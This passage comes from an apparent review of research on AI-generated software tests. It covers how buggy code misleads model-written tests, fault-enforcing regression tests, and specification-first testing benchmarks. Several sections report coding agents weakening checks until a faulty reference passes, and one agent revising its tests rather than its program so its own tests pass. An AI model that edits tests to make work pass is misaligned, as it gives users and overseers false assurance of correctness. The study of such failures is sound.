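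The advantage of tests written from the description does not seem to come from trying more inputs. With chain of verification, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but detected fewer faults. Adding the code to the description changed line coverage by less than half a percentage point for every model. Tests written from the description recognised the faulty behaviour more often than the others, although they often triggered it less frequently. The difference is therefore probably in the expected results, which Konstantinou and colleagues did not check directly.

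In *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, Canedo (2026) changed only the expected results and left the program as it was. One circular check, rewritten to take its expected result from a published procedure, caught 8 more of 46 mutants (copies of the program with small planted faults). Making the opposite change to a sound check lost 4 of 19. These numbers are small and come from one set of modules, but they support the same explanation.

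The main limits of the Konstantinou experiment are its short, self-contained tasks and its mostly small models, neither of which is typical of an agent working in a large project.

### Bugs from real projects

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, used 318 methods from 17 Java projects, each in two versions: one with a bug that developers had made, and one with the bug fixed. One method is supposed to compare two pieces of text by their contents, whatever type of object holds them. Its buggy version returns false when one text is a plain string and the other is a `StringBuilder`, a Java object for assembling text. A model shown this version wrote a test asserting that `"abc"` and a `StringBuilder` containing "abc" are unequal.

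Zhao and colleagues call a test misguided if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one. Huang and colleagues had used a looser measure, counting every test that passed on the buggy code. About 94% of those tests also pass on the fixed code, since a buggy method usually behaves correctly on most inputs. This criticism applies only to that measure and does not affect the earlier accuracy and detection figures.

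With the buggy code in the prompt, 3.84% of the tests asserted the bug and 2.98% exposed it, on average across 11 models. With the fixed code, the figures were 0.46% and 8.51%. To find a remedy that doesn't require the fixed code, the researchers had each model write a description of what the buggy method was meant to do, with a warning that the code might be wrong. They then compared four prompts, all of which kept the method's signature and other parts of its class:

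| In the prompt | Tests that assert the bug | Tests that expose the bug | Methods whose bug at least one test exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% | 45 of 318 |
| Buggy code and description | 3.80% | 3.17% | 52 of 318 |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% | 73 of 318 |
| Neither | 1.62% | 2.52% | 55 of 318 |

The description helped much more when it replaced the code than when it accompanied it. Models given neither had to guess the method's purpose from its name and surroundings, yet they exposed bugs in more methods than models that could read the buggy code. The first and third rows correspond to 14% and 23% of the methods, close to the 14% and 25% that Konstantinou and colleagues found with different bugs, models and programming languages. Such a close match is partly luck, because each study chose its faults by its own rules, but the difference between the two rows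 looks real.

Better models may not solve this. The models that wrote the most bug-exposing tests from fixed code also wrote the most misguided tests from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90. This is partly because some models wrote more tests than others, and the correlation between the percentages is 0.72. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, expected the buggy behavior in 4.61% of their tests, compared with 2.94% for other models. Presumably, a model that understands code well can predict more accurately what buggy code will do. However, Huang and colleagues had found no clear link between coding ability and being misled, and neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026.

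### Tests that protect a fault

A misguided test does more harm once it joins a project's permanent test suite. Charoosaei and colleagues, who call such tests fault-enforcing, followed them through the later history of three Python projects: SciPy, the quantum-computing framework Qiskit and the data-analysis library pandas. They took 145 pull requests and planted 60,780 small faults in and around the changed code. They dropped every fault that the project's own tests caught, as well as any that a model could not expose in eight attempts even with the original code for comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote regression tests from the old code, the faulty new code and the difference between them. This left 16,416 faults, each with a generated test:

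| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test locks in the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Test reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Test passes on faulty and correct code | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Test fails on faulty and correct code | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Generated tests locked in a fault 3.5 to 6.5 times as often as they revealed one. The exact rates are uncertain because a few pull requests account for many of the cases (SciPy's rate of 16.9% has a 95% interval of 8.4% to 26.2%). Still, generated tests locked in at least one planted fault in 92 of the 145 pull requests.

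This ratio reflects the tool's rules as well as the model's judgement. Like the generators described earlier, the tool accepted only tests that passed on the existing code, so no accepted test could reveal the fault. All the revealing tests in the table still failed after six rounds of revision. The researchers kept them for the study, but an ordinary tool would have discarded them. The model also had no written requirement to consult and relied mainly on the code for expected behaviour, so the experiment cannot show how much a specification would have helped.

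To see whether later development would fix the problem, Charoosaei and colleagues reapplied each protected fault to the project after every later pull request in their sample (up to 49) and reran its test. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still protected their fault. Nearly all the rest dropped out because someone had rewritten the code that contained the fault. Only seven of the 2,480 tests began to detect their fault. The projects' own tests eventually caught 36% of the protected faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. A wrong expectation is thus rarely corrected when nobody compares it with the intended behaviour. However, these faults were artificial and some were unrealistically obvious, so real ones might fare differently.

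### Checking one requirement at a time

The experiments so far mostly count the faults that tests catch. A check must also be sound, meaning that it accepts all correct programs, including those that differ from the one the tester saw. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both fault detection and soundness on 291 tasks from 13 real Python projects.

The researchers began with 30 software features that already had a written specification, a correct implementation and a set of tests. Claude Opus 5 split each specification into single requirements, copying the original wording. For each requirement, it then wrote a *violating implementation*, which breaks that requirement but no others. The researchers kept a violating implementation only if it passed the project's own tests and visibly behaved differently from the correct version on some inputs. GPT-5.6-sol, a model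 from another company, also had to agree in at least two of three votes that the difference broke the requirement.

They also needed programs that a good check should accept. For these *valid alternatives*, they reused implementations written to violate neighbouring requirements. Suppose a function must put its results in a certain order and leave its input unchanged. A version that alters its input but orders the results properly is wrong overall, yet a check of the ordering should accept it. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the tasks by hand and confirmed 98% of the models' decisions.

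A coding agent then received one requirement, the project's code and a reference implementation. It was told to treat the requirement as the standard, because the reference might be wrong. It had to write a generator of test inputs and a check that would work on any valid input. These resemble the two parts of a property-based test, but without random sampling. Zhong and colleagues call the result *faithful* if the check rejects the violating implementation and accepts the correct one and the valid alternatives.

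One task comes from astropy, an astronomy library. A function that validates a setting must raise a `TypeError` if the value is anything other than `None`, a string or a `Cosmology` object. The violating implementation also lets numbers through. GPT-5.6-sol wrote a faithful check, which in outline does this:

```python
def check_case(case):
    value = case["args"][0]
    if value is None or isinstance(value, (str, Cosmology)):
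        return  # the requirement does not cover these values
    with pytest.raises(TypeError):
        target(value)
```

The early `return` keeps the check from asserting too much. If the check had also tested for a particular error message, it could have rejected a program that the requirement permits. In other tasks, a check can assert too little. For example, in the plotting library seaborn, the violating implementation of a histogram keeps the outermost bin edges in place and shifts the others by 0.1. A check that tests only the range and the number of bins accepts it.

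In the main experiment, the reference was the correct implementation. These are the results for the four agents:

| Agent | Detected the violation | Raised a false alarm | Faithful | Coverage of relevant code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% | 82.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% | 72.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% | 75.1% |
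| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% | 84.3% |

GPT-5.6-sol detected more faults than GLM-5.3 but also raised more false alarms. They differ by one point in faithfulness, which is well within the margin of error. A benchmark that counted only detected faults would put GPT-5.6-sol clearly ahead.

The detection rates are far higher than the 14% and 25% in the earlier experiment, but the figures aren't comparable. These agents were stronger, could run code and revise their work over as many as 80 steps, and had one precise requirement to check instead of a whole task. They also saw a correct program.

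Some of the false alarms are less serious than the name suggests. On the 100 tasks for which Zhong and colleagues report the breakdown, GPT-5.6-sol raised false alarms on 21 but rejected the correct implementation on only 4. On the other 17, it rejected only programs that were faulty in a way the requirement did not cover. Such a rejection might be useful to a team that ran all of its checks together, but it would mislead anyone who used the check to find out *which* requirement a program had broken.

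The agents often missed violations because of their checks rather than their inputs. Zhong and colleagues reran the agents' checks, where they could, on inputs known to expose the violation. With these inputs, the checks caught about a quarter of the violations that Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had missed, about half of those GLM-5.3 had missed, and two-thirds of those GPT-5.6-sol had missed. Even on the most generous count, poor inputs explained no more than 42% of any agent's failures.

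### When the reference is secretly wrong

Zhong and colleagues then repeated 100 of the tasks with the violating implementation as the reference. The requirement and the instructions stayed the same, so an agent that followed the requirement should have written much the same check as before. Instead, faithfulness fell by 19 to 31 points:

| Agent | Detected the violation | Rejected the correct implementation | Faithful |
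|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 83% → 78% | 4% → 29% | 65% → 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% → 33% | 4% → 31% | 52% → 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% → 67% | 15% → 41% | 52% → 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75% → 44% | 0% → 12% | 68% → 39% |

The agents went wrong in two ways, depending on what they did when their own check rejected the reference. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually treated the check as faulty and weakened it until the reference passed. Because the reference was itself the violating implementation, their detection rates fell by about 30 points. Claude Opus 5 sometimes produced a check that accepted the violating implementation and rejected the correct one.

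Regression-test tools weaken checks automatically, and agents also do this when they test their own code. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) analyses 249 failed attempts by coding agents at engineering calculations. In one, the agent revised its tests but not its program. The program passed the revised tests but failed three of the benchmark's five checks.

GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually concluded, often correctly, that the reference was at fault. Their detection rates barely changed, but their checks now enforced conditions that were not in the requirement, so they rejected the correct implementation 25 or 26 points more often than before. This is probably because an overly strict check fails on a correct reference, which reveals the problem with the check. When the reference is wrong, the same failure looks like a successful detection, so nothing prompts the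 agent to reconsider the check. The detection rates therefore somewhat overstate how well these two agents find faults, because an overly strict check can reject a wrong program without detecting its actual fault.

GPT-5.6-sol's result is still a counterexample to the strongest claim about circularity. The only program it saw was faulty, yet 46% of its checks were faithful, so a capable agent with one clear requirement does not simply copy the code. But all four agents had the requirement in the prompt and were explicitly told to prefer it to the code, and the wrong code still affected their checks, so supplying a specification does not ensure that the tester follows it. SpecGuardBench always shows the agent an implementation, so it doesn't measure how much agents would gain from working without one or from reading the specification before the code.

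### What blind tests still miss

Hiding the code from the tester, the obvious remedy, still leaves most of the hard faults undetected. Konstantinou and colleagues measured the 25% detection rate with the code hidden, so tests that the code could not have influenced missed three-quarters of the faults.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* examines more closely why generated tests miss faults, using the same five models and an overlapping set of benchmarks. The models wrote 233,300 programs, of which 73,785 were faulty. Most of those were easy to catch, so the study kept 6,066 harder faults, at most one per task for each model. For roughly a third of these, the generated tests included an input that made the faulty program behave differently from the reference. The tests detected only 1% to 2% of the faults, because the expected results were wrong or missing. This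 rate is much lower than the 14% in the other experiment, partly because the faults were harder. The test generator also ran with its default settings, whereas Konstantinou and colleagues had restricted it to repairing compilation errors.

The specification-derived oracles in the previous section came from a second round, in which the models rewrote the expected results with the code hidden. Detection rose by only about 6.6 percentage points on average. In the best case it rose from 1% to 28.6%, so the code had been misleading the models.

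Some of the remaining wrong expectations may be ordinary mistakes in working out a result. Others probably come from misreading the task, which hiding the code does not prevent. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* describes a clear example from a calculation of how a metal hardens as it deforms. The model Kimi K3 misinterpreted one of the material's parameters and used that interpretation in both its program and its tests' expected results. The program passed all of the model's tests but failed four of the benchmark's five checks. A blind test based on the same interpretation would also have passed.

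Misreadings also seem to be common when agents work from detailed specifications. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents extend software in stages. When an agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, its code also passed the benchmark's hidden tests only 52.7% of the time, and 24.5% of the time after a stage that had gone wrong. In 239 of the failed stages, the agent had started from sound code and its passing tests covered every criterion in the specification. Wrong logic or a misread specification accounted for 54.4% of these failures, and a missed case or a partial implementation for 24.3%.

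## An experiment that gives or withholds the specification

Hiding the code from testers removes one source of wrong expectations, but they still need to know what the program should do. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) measures how much a written list of rules helps them. In the main experiment, no tester saw the program, so faulty code could not mislead them and affect the results.

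The experiment used 26 small Python tasks, each with a short prose request (the "ticket"), a list of rules, a reference implementation and a test suite hidden from all the models. A coding model wrote a function from the ticket alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests for that function under several prompts, some of which included the rules. Under the main prompts, it wrote exactly as many tests as there were rules, usually four or five. If a test failed, a model received a description of the failure and revised the function. The result counted as correct if it passed the hidden suite, which covered more than the rules did.

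The main comparison is between two of these prompts. One gave the tester the ticket and the rules and asked for one test per rule. The other gave it only the ticket, but told it to include invalid inputs, error conditions and boundary values.

### A missing check

One task was to clamp a number to a range, so that clamping 15 to the range from 0 to 10 gives 10. Three of its four rules describe the ordinary cases: return the lower limit if the number is below it, the upper limit if the number is above it, and otherwise the number itself. The remaining rule is that the function must raise an error if the lower limit is greater than the upper one. A typical draft was a single line:

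```python
def clamp(x, lo, hi):
    return max(lo, min(x, hi))
```

In Python, one test per rule could look like this:

```python
def test_clamp():
    assert clamp(-5, 0, 10) == 0
    assert clamp(15, 0, 10) == 10
    assert clamp(5, 0, 10) == 5
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        clamp(5, 10, 0)
```

The draft passes the first three checks. In the last one, the smaller of 5 and 0 is 0, and the larger of 10 and 0 is 10, so the function returns 10 without raising an error and the test fails.

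All six drafts of `clamp` had this fault. Tests written from the rules caught it every time, while tests written with the edge-case prompt caught it twice. But on a function that returns one page of a list, tests written with the same prompt caught all six drafts that accepted a page number below 1. A general instruction to test invalid inputs works when the invalid input is obvious.

### What each tester caught

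Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote three drafts for eight core tasks. Of the 48 drafts, 30 were faulty. Haeri and Ghelichi tried seven ways of testing them:

| What the tester received | Faulty drafts caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Ticket | 0 |
| Ticket, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| Ticket, with an instruction to list the behaviours first | 2 |
| Ticket, with an instruction to cover edge cases | 18 |
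| Ticket, with an instruction to write property-based tests | 28 |
| Ticket and rules, as a paragraph | 27 |
| Ticket and rules, as a checklist | 30 |

The format of the rules mattered little. When the rules were written as a paragraph, the tester missed three faulty drafts, all from one task, splitting a sum of money into near-equal parts. The tester had the relevant rule but did not write a test that triggered the fault.

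Haeri and Ghelichi conclude that the specification's content causes the improvement. The property-based result complicates this, because that tester had only the ticket and still caught one more fault than the tester given the rules in a paragraph. Its general knowledge of such functions evidently supplied most of the missing checks. It also tried a large batch of random inputs, so the testers' budgets were not equal. On these tasks, then, the rules were not necessary for finding most of the faults. Their main advantage over property-based testing was fewer false alarms.

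All the drafts for five of the eight core tasks were faulty and all those for the other three were correct, so the 30 faulty drafts are not 30 separate mistakes. Haeri and Ghelichi allow for this by also counting each task once. Across 18 tasks of this kind, the rules led to more correct programs than the edge-case prompt on nine and made no difference on the other nine (p = 0.002). The same test on the eight core tasks alone gives p = 0.06.

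In a side experiment, the tester also saw the code of 24 faulty drafts. It still caught all 24 when it had the rules, but with only the ticket and the edge-case instruction it caught none, down from seven without the code. The agents in SpecGuardBench were more influenced by faulty code, even though they had a written requirement. Unlike this tester, which only wrote tests, they could run the code and see their own checks fail on it.

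### Requirements that the tester invented

One of the eight core functions converts Roman numerals to integers. Two of the 15 sets of properties that the property-based tester wrote required this function to raise an error for `"IIII"`, presumably because the standard way to write 4 is `"IV"`. The reference implementation adds up the symbols and returns 4. The written rules permit this result because they require an error only for an empty string or an invalid character. Both sets of properties therefore rejected a correct program.

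Someone who wanted to validate Roman numerals strictly might well ask for the invented requirement. But the ticket left open whether it applied, so the tester had to guess, and the guess made a sensible property unsound.

The edge-case prompt led to similar guesses. Haeri and Ghelichi report that it produced false alarms on 33% of checks of correct code, against 0% with the rules. This comparison covers only three tasks, and the 33% represents one of them, where all the wrong expectations concern a single input. The function in that task converts a positive integer to a spreadsheet column name, so that 1 becomes A and 27 becomes AA. All three test suites tried 0 and expected an error, but the reference returns an empty string.

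A wrong expectation does more harm when a model then repairs the code to satisfy it. One function turns a number of seconds into text, and its rules say to leave out units that are zero, so 3,600 seconds should become `"1h"`. When the tester was not given that rule, its expected output was `"1h 0m 0s"`. All drafts of this function were correct after repair with the tests written from the rules, but none were after repair with the edge-case tests. Each set of tests had caught 40 of the 42 faulty drafts across the six tasks in that batch, so the difference did not show up in the detection rate.

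Mutation testing would not have revealed it either. On ten tasks, the edge-case tests detected 95.9% of the mutants and the rule-based tests 93.9%. On the duration function, the edge-case tests scored higher because their wrong expectations failed on more of the mutants.

### Other models and outside judges

Haeri and Ghelichi repeated the comparison on more tasks and with models from other companies. The table gives the share of programs that were correct after one round of repair:

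| Setting | Edge-case prompt | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| 8 core tasks, Claude models | 60% | 100% |
| 4 further tasks, Claude models | 25% | 61% |
| 6 further tasks, Claude models | 78% | 96% |
| 12 tasks, GPT-5.3-codex | 72% | 100% |
| 12 tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 92% |

On the core tasks, 38% of the drafts were correct before any testing. The edge-case tests caught 18 faulty drafts there, but repair fully fixed only 11 of them, because the failing tests did not cover everything that was wrong. The rules helped even in the last two rows, where one model wrote the code, the tests and the repairs.

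The 61% in the second row shows that a rule does not guarantee a useful test. For example, one function splits a list into chunks of a given size, which the rule requires to be at least 1. The tester tried a size of 0 and missed the fault, because the faulty drafts raised an error for 0 but accepted −1.

A researcher who writes the tasks, the rules and the hidden tests could easily favour one side without meaning to. Haeri and Ghelichi therefore also used standards and libraries that other people had written as the judge of correctness:

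| Judge of correctness | Faults caught: edge-case prompt | Faults caught: rules | False alarms: edge-case prompt | False alarms: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published standards and conventions | 32% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Python's standard library | 83% | 100% | 68% | 0% |
| The machine-learning libraries Transformers and NLTK | 40% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Python's `packaging` library | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

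The last row is based on only two correct programs. The standard-library row is based on 17, so it is better evidence that a tester without the rules raises false alarms. Haeri and Ghelichi also combined up to eight independent edge-case suites for the published standards. One suite caught nine of the 29 faults, two caught 15, and eight still caught 15. The missed faults concerned details such as leading zeros in an internet address, which the tester never tried.

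The size of the effect on the core tasks is uncertain. When Haeri and Ghelichi ran some of the extra experiments through a different programming interface, the same Sonnet 4.6 tester with the edge-case prompt caught all 30 faulty core drafts, not 18. Claude Opus 4.8, a larger model, caught only half of them. The published-standards comparison also used that interface and still showed a large gap, so the rules do seem to help, but 18 out of 30 is not a stable measurement of what this tester can do without them.

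### Incomplete and wrong rules

When Haeri and Ghelichi then removed the rules about invalid input, the tests detected faults in only six drafts, down from 30. Which rules the tester had mattered more than how many. With the first half of the rules in their usual order, which puts the error rules last, the tests caught 30% of the faults. When the error rules were moved to the front, the first rule alone was enough to catch 70%, and the first half caught all of them.

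The study describes this decline as graceful because the remaining tests were still accurate and nothing broke silently. For a user, however, the loss is silent, because the other 24 faulty drafts pass every test and no failure indicates that a rule is missing.

They also tried adding one wrong rule per task under which the faulty behavior was correct, such as returning an empty list when someone asks to split money among a negative number of people. The tests still caught all 30 faulty drafts, because the correct rule remained on the list and produced its own test. The five tasks had 24 correct rules and five wrong ones, each tested once in each of a task's three suites, for a total of 87 tests. Fifteen of these, one in every suite, had wrong expected results, so every suite would also have rejected a correct program. In practice, a wrong rule is more likely to replace the correct one than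 to be listed alongside it. The experiment did not cover that case, in which the faulty draft would probably pass the test.

Most teams would rather have a model write the rules. When Sonnet 4.6 derived them from the ticket, tests based on its rules caught only 47% of the faults. Its fourth rule for `clamp`, for instance, covered the harmless case in which the two limits are equal. When the prompt asked for error and boundary conditions, detection rose to 100%, but false alarms rose from 0% to 33%. One rule, for example, required Roman numerals to be in capitals, so the tests rejected a program that accepted `"iv"`. By Haeri and Ghelichi's count, a person would have needed to add or correct only five of the 38 rules, but would have had to know how each function should behave.

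### What the coding model was not told

The tester received the rules but the coding model never did, so some of the improvement may come from information that was missing from the coder's prompt and reached it later through failing tests. If the ticket had included the rule about reversed limits, `clamp` might have been right from the start. Separating the effect of this information from the effect of testing would require giving the rules to the coder alone, to the tester alone, to both and to neither. Haeri and Ghelichi ran only the conditions in which the tester alone or neither had the rules.

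The drafts may not even have been faulty. NumPy, a widely used numerical library for Python, has a similar function that also returns a number when the limits are reversed. *TestJack* (2026), which describes a way to audit coding benchmarks, says that if most models skip a requirement the prompt never states, the defect is in the prompt, not the code. Every draft of the five tasks was faulty, so under this rule the defect in all 30 would be in the tickets. But *TestJack* acknowledges that models may also widely skip a clear requirement.

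Two of the study's side experiments approximate the missing control. In the first, an early version of the tickets for the standard-library tasks named the function to reimplement, and the coding models reproduced it almost perfectly. Haeri and Ghelichi then removed the names so that there would be faults to find. In the second, they used 24 problems from HumanEval+, a public benchmark, and derived the rules from the same descriptions the coder received. The advantage of the rules disappeared, though only 22 of 360 drafts were faulty. The tests caught 13 of those with the rules and 14 without them.

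Haeri and Ghelichi interpret the HumanEval+ result as showing that rules help with only some kinds of fault. They had also found no faults in 45 solutions to tasks where the difficulty was in the algorithm. Their interpretation is reasonable, but the HumanEval+ result also fits the idea that rules help a tester mainly when they contain something the coder did not know. The experiment's 22 faults are too few to decide between the two explanations.

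Other research confirms that missing information alone produces faults like these. In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) removed requirements from 49 programming problems and checked whether programs that passed a visible test also met the removed requirements. On average, 54.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs did not. For 45 of the 47 problems they could score, either all or none of the model's programs failed. One problem was to return the unique elements of a list in sorted order, and no program sorted them when the prompt left out the order. For a problem about finding the prime factors of a number, every program returned them in ascending order, because the usual algorithm finds them that way. The models seem to follow a default that may or may not be what the user wanted, which would explain why Haeri and Ghelichi's drafts were all faulty on some tasks and all correct on others.

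The same gap appears in *ContractEval*, a benchmark that checks whether programs reject invalid inputs. Under standard prompting, five open-source models solved 75% to 82% of its tasks when the inputs were valid, but none of their programs enforced the required checks on invalid ones.

Models write correct code more often when they have the full requirements. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted details from 419 competition problems and let models ask questions before writing code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 38.2% of the trimmed problems and 48.8% of the complete ones. Across all the models, deleting details lowered the solve rate by 7.8 to 19.8 percentage points. The models still failed about half of the complete problems, so tests would have had many errors to catch even when the prompt left nothing out.

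The coder and the tester worked from different documents, so the design also rules out the hardest form of circularity, in which both misread the same rule in the same way. The experiment shows that a tester with a clear and correct rule can expose a coder's wrong guess. But only the small HumanEval+ experiment, among those described here, resembles the case where one agent writes both the code and the tests from a single specification.

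### Harder faults and vaguer descriptions

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* seems to support the opposite conclusion. Even when its test suites were written from a description, with the code hidden, and used inputs that triggered the faults, the best suite caught only 28.6% of the faults.

Part of the difference arises because the 28.6% is a share of all the faults, including those that no test in the suite triggered, while the models rewrote expected results only for tests that already triggered a fault. The study selected its suites by three criteria, and only those selected by mutation testing improved. On average, these suites triggered 32% of the faults and detected 8.5% after the rewriting. That is about a quarter of the faults they triggered, which is still a poor result for tests that already had the right inputs.

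The suites selected for line or branch coverage triggered at least as many faults but did not improve. The study's explanation is that rewriting changes only the expected results, not the inputs. But this is also true of the suites that did improve, so the lack of improvement looks like an artefact of the method, and a specification may help more than the study reports.

The faults were also much harder to detect. The study discarded every fault that at least a quarter of the available tests triggered, then kept only the hardest remaining one for each task and model. Haeri and Ghelichi kept every faulty draft, and their faults were mostly missing checks that a single well-chosen input exposes. On HumanEval problems, which both studies used, Haeri and Ghelichi's tests caught about 60% of the unfiltered faults, with or without the rules, while the rewritten suites caught at most 9.5% of the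 hardest ones. The rules cannot explain that contrast, so the choice of faults probably explains much of it. The testers may explain some of the rest, since several in the second study were small models.

The two studies also use different kinds of specification. Haeri and Ghelichi's rules name the exact behaviour that the coder left out. In the other study, the specification was the benchmark's task description, and any difference from the reference implementation's output counted as a fault. If the description leaves a detail open, a program can differ from the reference without contradicting anything the tester could read. Half of the programs came from deliberately defective versions of the descriptions, which *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) introduced. The tester probably knew more than the coder for those programs, but for the other half it knew no more and may have misread the same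 sentence.

Finally, some expected results are harder to work out than others. For the last rule of `clamp`, a test only has to check that the function raises an error. For a BigCodeBench task, which may involve several outside libraries, the model writing the test often has to work out an exact output without running a correct program, even if the description is clear.

### Contracts inferred from the code

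Much existing software has no written specification. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026) had an agent write one from the code. The agent first described each function's preconditions, its postconditions (what must be true once it has run) and any undefined behaviour, using comments and other parts of the project as further evidence. It then wrote tests from this specification. A second agent, using the same model (Gemini 3 Flash), wrote tests without writing a specification first.

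The researchers used 90 bugs from Google's production software. They gave both agents the fixed code without its existing tests, then ran the tests each agent wrote on the buggy version. After one attempt, the agent with the contract had caught 41.1% of the bugs and the agent without it had caught 36.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. After five attempts, the figures were 63.2% and 53.4% (p = 0.035).

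Writing the contract used 38% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes, but this extra computation does not seem to explain the improvement. Three attempts with a contract used fewer tokens than five without one, yet caught 56.6% of the bugs, compared with 53.4%. However, the difference is small, and the researchers did not test it for significance.

The content of the contract seems to matter more than having one. Tests caught the bug in 54.9% of runs when the contract covered the behaviour that the bug violated, and in 19.4% when it did not. The contract may not account for the whole difference, because a language model judged whether it covered each bug, and some bugs may simply be easier both to describe and to catch. Even with the right contract, many tests failed to use it. In 110 such runs, the most common problems were inputs too simple to trigger the bug (37 runs) and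 scenarios that the contract mentioned but the agent never tested (36 runs). Assertions were weak or missing in another 20 runs.

These contracts were largely derived from code that was already correct, so the experiment shows how well such tests would protect working software from a later mistake. It does not show whether an agent could find a bug in the code it infers the contract from, because the agent could write the bug into the contract as intended behaviour.

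Zhao and colleagues tested that case with descriptions that models had inferred from buggy Java methods. The descriptions helped mainly when they replaced the code in the prompt. The researchers' best prompt had the model look for logical mistakes and missing checks before describing what a correct version would do. On code without bugs, this approach raised about as many false alarms as showing the tester the code, so a team could use it without first knowing whether the code was faulty.

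## Comparisons on whole applications built by agents

Testing a whole application differs from testing a single function because the rules concern several users and long sequences of actions, one rule may appear in several parts of the code, and nobody has a complete list of the bugs. But there is usually a written specification, because people have to describe an application before an agent can build it.

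*ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents build web applications from such descriptions. Each product requirements document states in plain English what users can do and leaves every technical choice to the agent. A browser agent then uses the finished application, following test plans that people wrote. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got everything right on the first attempt only 46% of the time. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.8% of the tasks that involve building an application from scratch (Vaezipoor, *Vibe Check*). *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) covers larger products that grow through successive requests. The three strongest models pass up to 98% of its test plans but deliver a fully working product in at most 65% of builds.

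Circular tests cannot reveal some of these failures. Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, report that ViBench's failure analysis traced a substantial proportion of failures to requirements that the agent omitted or misunderstood, rather than to implementation mistakes. They therefore tested whether properties taken from the requirements document expose bugs that properties taken from the code miss. Their 25 applications came from two releases of ViBench. Claude Opus 4.6 had built 15 of them, and Claude Opus 5 had built the other 10, which have harder requirements and imitate products such as Discord, GitHub and Instagram.

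### Reading the document before the code

The main method uses a coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, and a long prompt that sets the order of work:

1. The agent reads only the requirements document and writes a list of *invariants*, which are properties in plain language. The code is already in its workspace, but the prompt forbids opening it.
2. It reads the code to find inputs, boundaries and sequences of operations that might break an invariant. It may now add, drop or refine invariants, but the prompt tells it never to treat the implementation as the oracle.
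3. It picks a few properties that seem likely to expose serious bugs.
4. It turns these into Hypothesis tests.
5. It runs the tests. When one passes, it tries other inputs and settings. When one fails, it checks that the failure is repeatable, that a real user could supply the input and that the property is legitimate.
6. It writes a report on each bug, with the failing input, a script that reproduces the problem and a suggested patch.

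Shukla and colleagues put the document first because, in spot checks, the agent had tied its tests closely to the implementation even when it had the specification. The agents in SpecGuardBench had a similar weakness. Haeri and Ghelichi avoided it in their main experiment by never showing the tester the code, but this also prevents the tester from searching the code for inputs that the rules don't mention.

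The prompt's checklist for failing tests, which comes from the baseline's prompt, includes a line about checking whether the property is actually claimed in the code. This line conflicts with the rest of the prompt, since an agent that took it literally could discard a real bug because the code contains no claim about the rule it breaks.

The code-derived baseline adapts Agentic PBT, an earlier agent that looks for bugs in Python packages. The baseline uses the same model and tools as the other method but receives only the code. Its prompt restricts it to properties for which the code gives explicit evidence, in comments, docstrings (descriptions attached to functions) or the way other code uses a function. It then writes tests, runs them, examines the failures and reports bugs in much the same way as the other method. Each method took about half an hour and cost about $8 in model use per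 application.

### What the two agents found

Since ViBench has no list of known bugs, another Claude Opus 5 agent reviewed the failing tests. For each application it received the code, the requirements document and both agents' failing tests, without labels to show which agent had written which. It decided whether each property was valid and the inputs reasonable, located the fault in the code, and grouped tests that exposed the same fault. Shukla and colleagues call the results candidate bugs:

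| | Specification-first agent | Code-derived baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Tests that exposed a candidate bug | 34% | 13% |
| Candidate bugs | 126 | 113 |
| Candidate bugs that only this agent found | 56 | 43 |

The two agents found 169 distinct bugs in total, including 70 that both found. The specification-first agent's lead of 13 could easily be due to chance. It found more bugs on 14 applications, fewer on 6 and the same number on 5 (p = 0.12). When the researchers ran each method three times and reviewed all the results together, the baseline found slightly more bugs on average (118, 130 and 131, compared with 131, 115 and 123 for the specification-first agent).

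The kinds of bug differ more clearly. These are the bugs that only one agent found in the main comparison:

| Kind of bug | Only the specification-first agent | Only the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Input handling | 9 (16%) | 21 (49%) |
| Logic and computation | 15 (27%) | 8 (19%) |
| State and lifecycle | 19 (34%) | 5 (12%) |
| Concurrency | 7 (13%) | 4 (9%) |
| Access control and identity | 6 (11%) | 5 (12%) |

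State and lifecycle bugs leave the application's records out of date or in a state its rules forbid. Input-handling bugs mostly involve a malformed or oversized value that the application should have rejected. The split makes sense because a requirements document describes what users do over time, while code shows how each routine treats its inputs. It also held when the agents ran again, with input handling making up 26% to 27% of the specification-first agent's bugs in every run and 42% to 48% of the baseline's.

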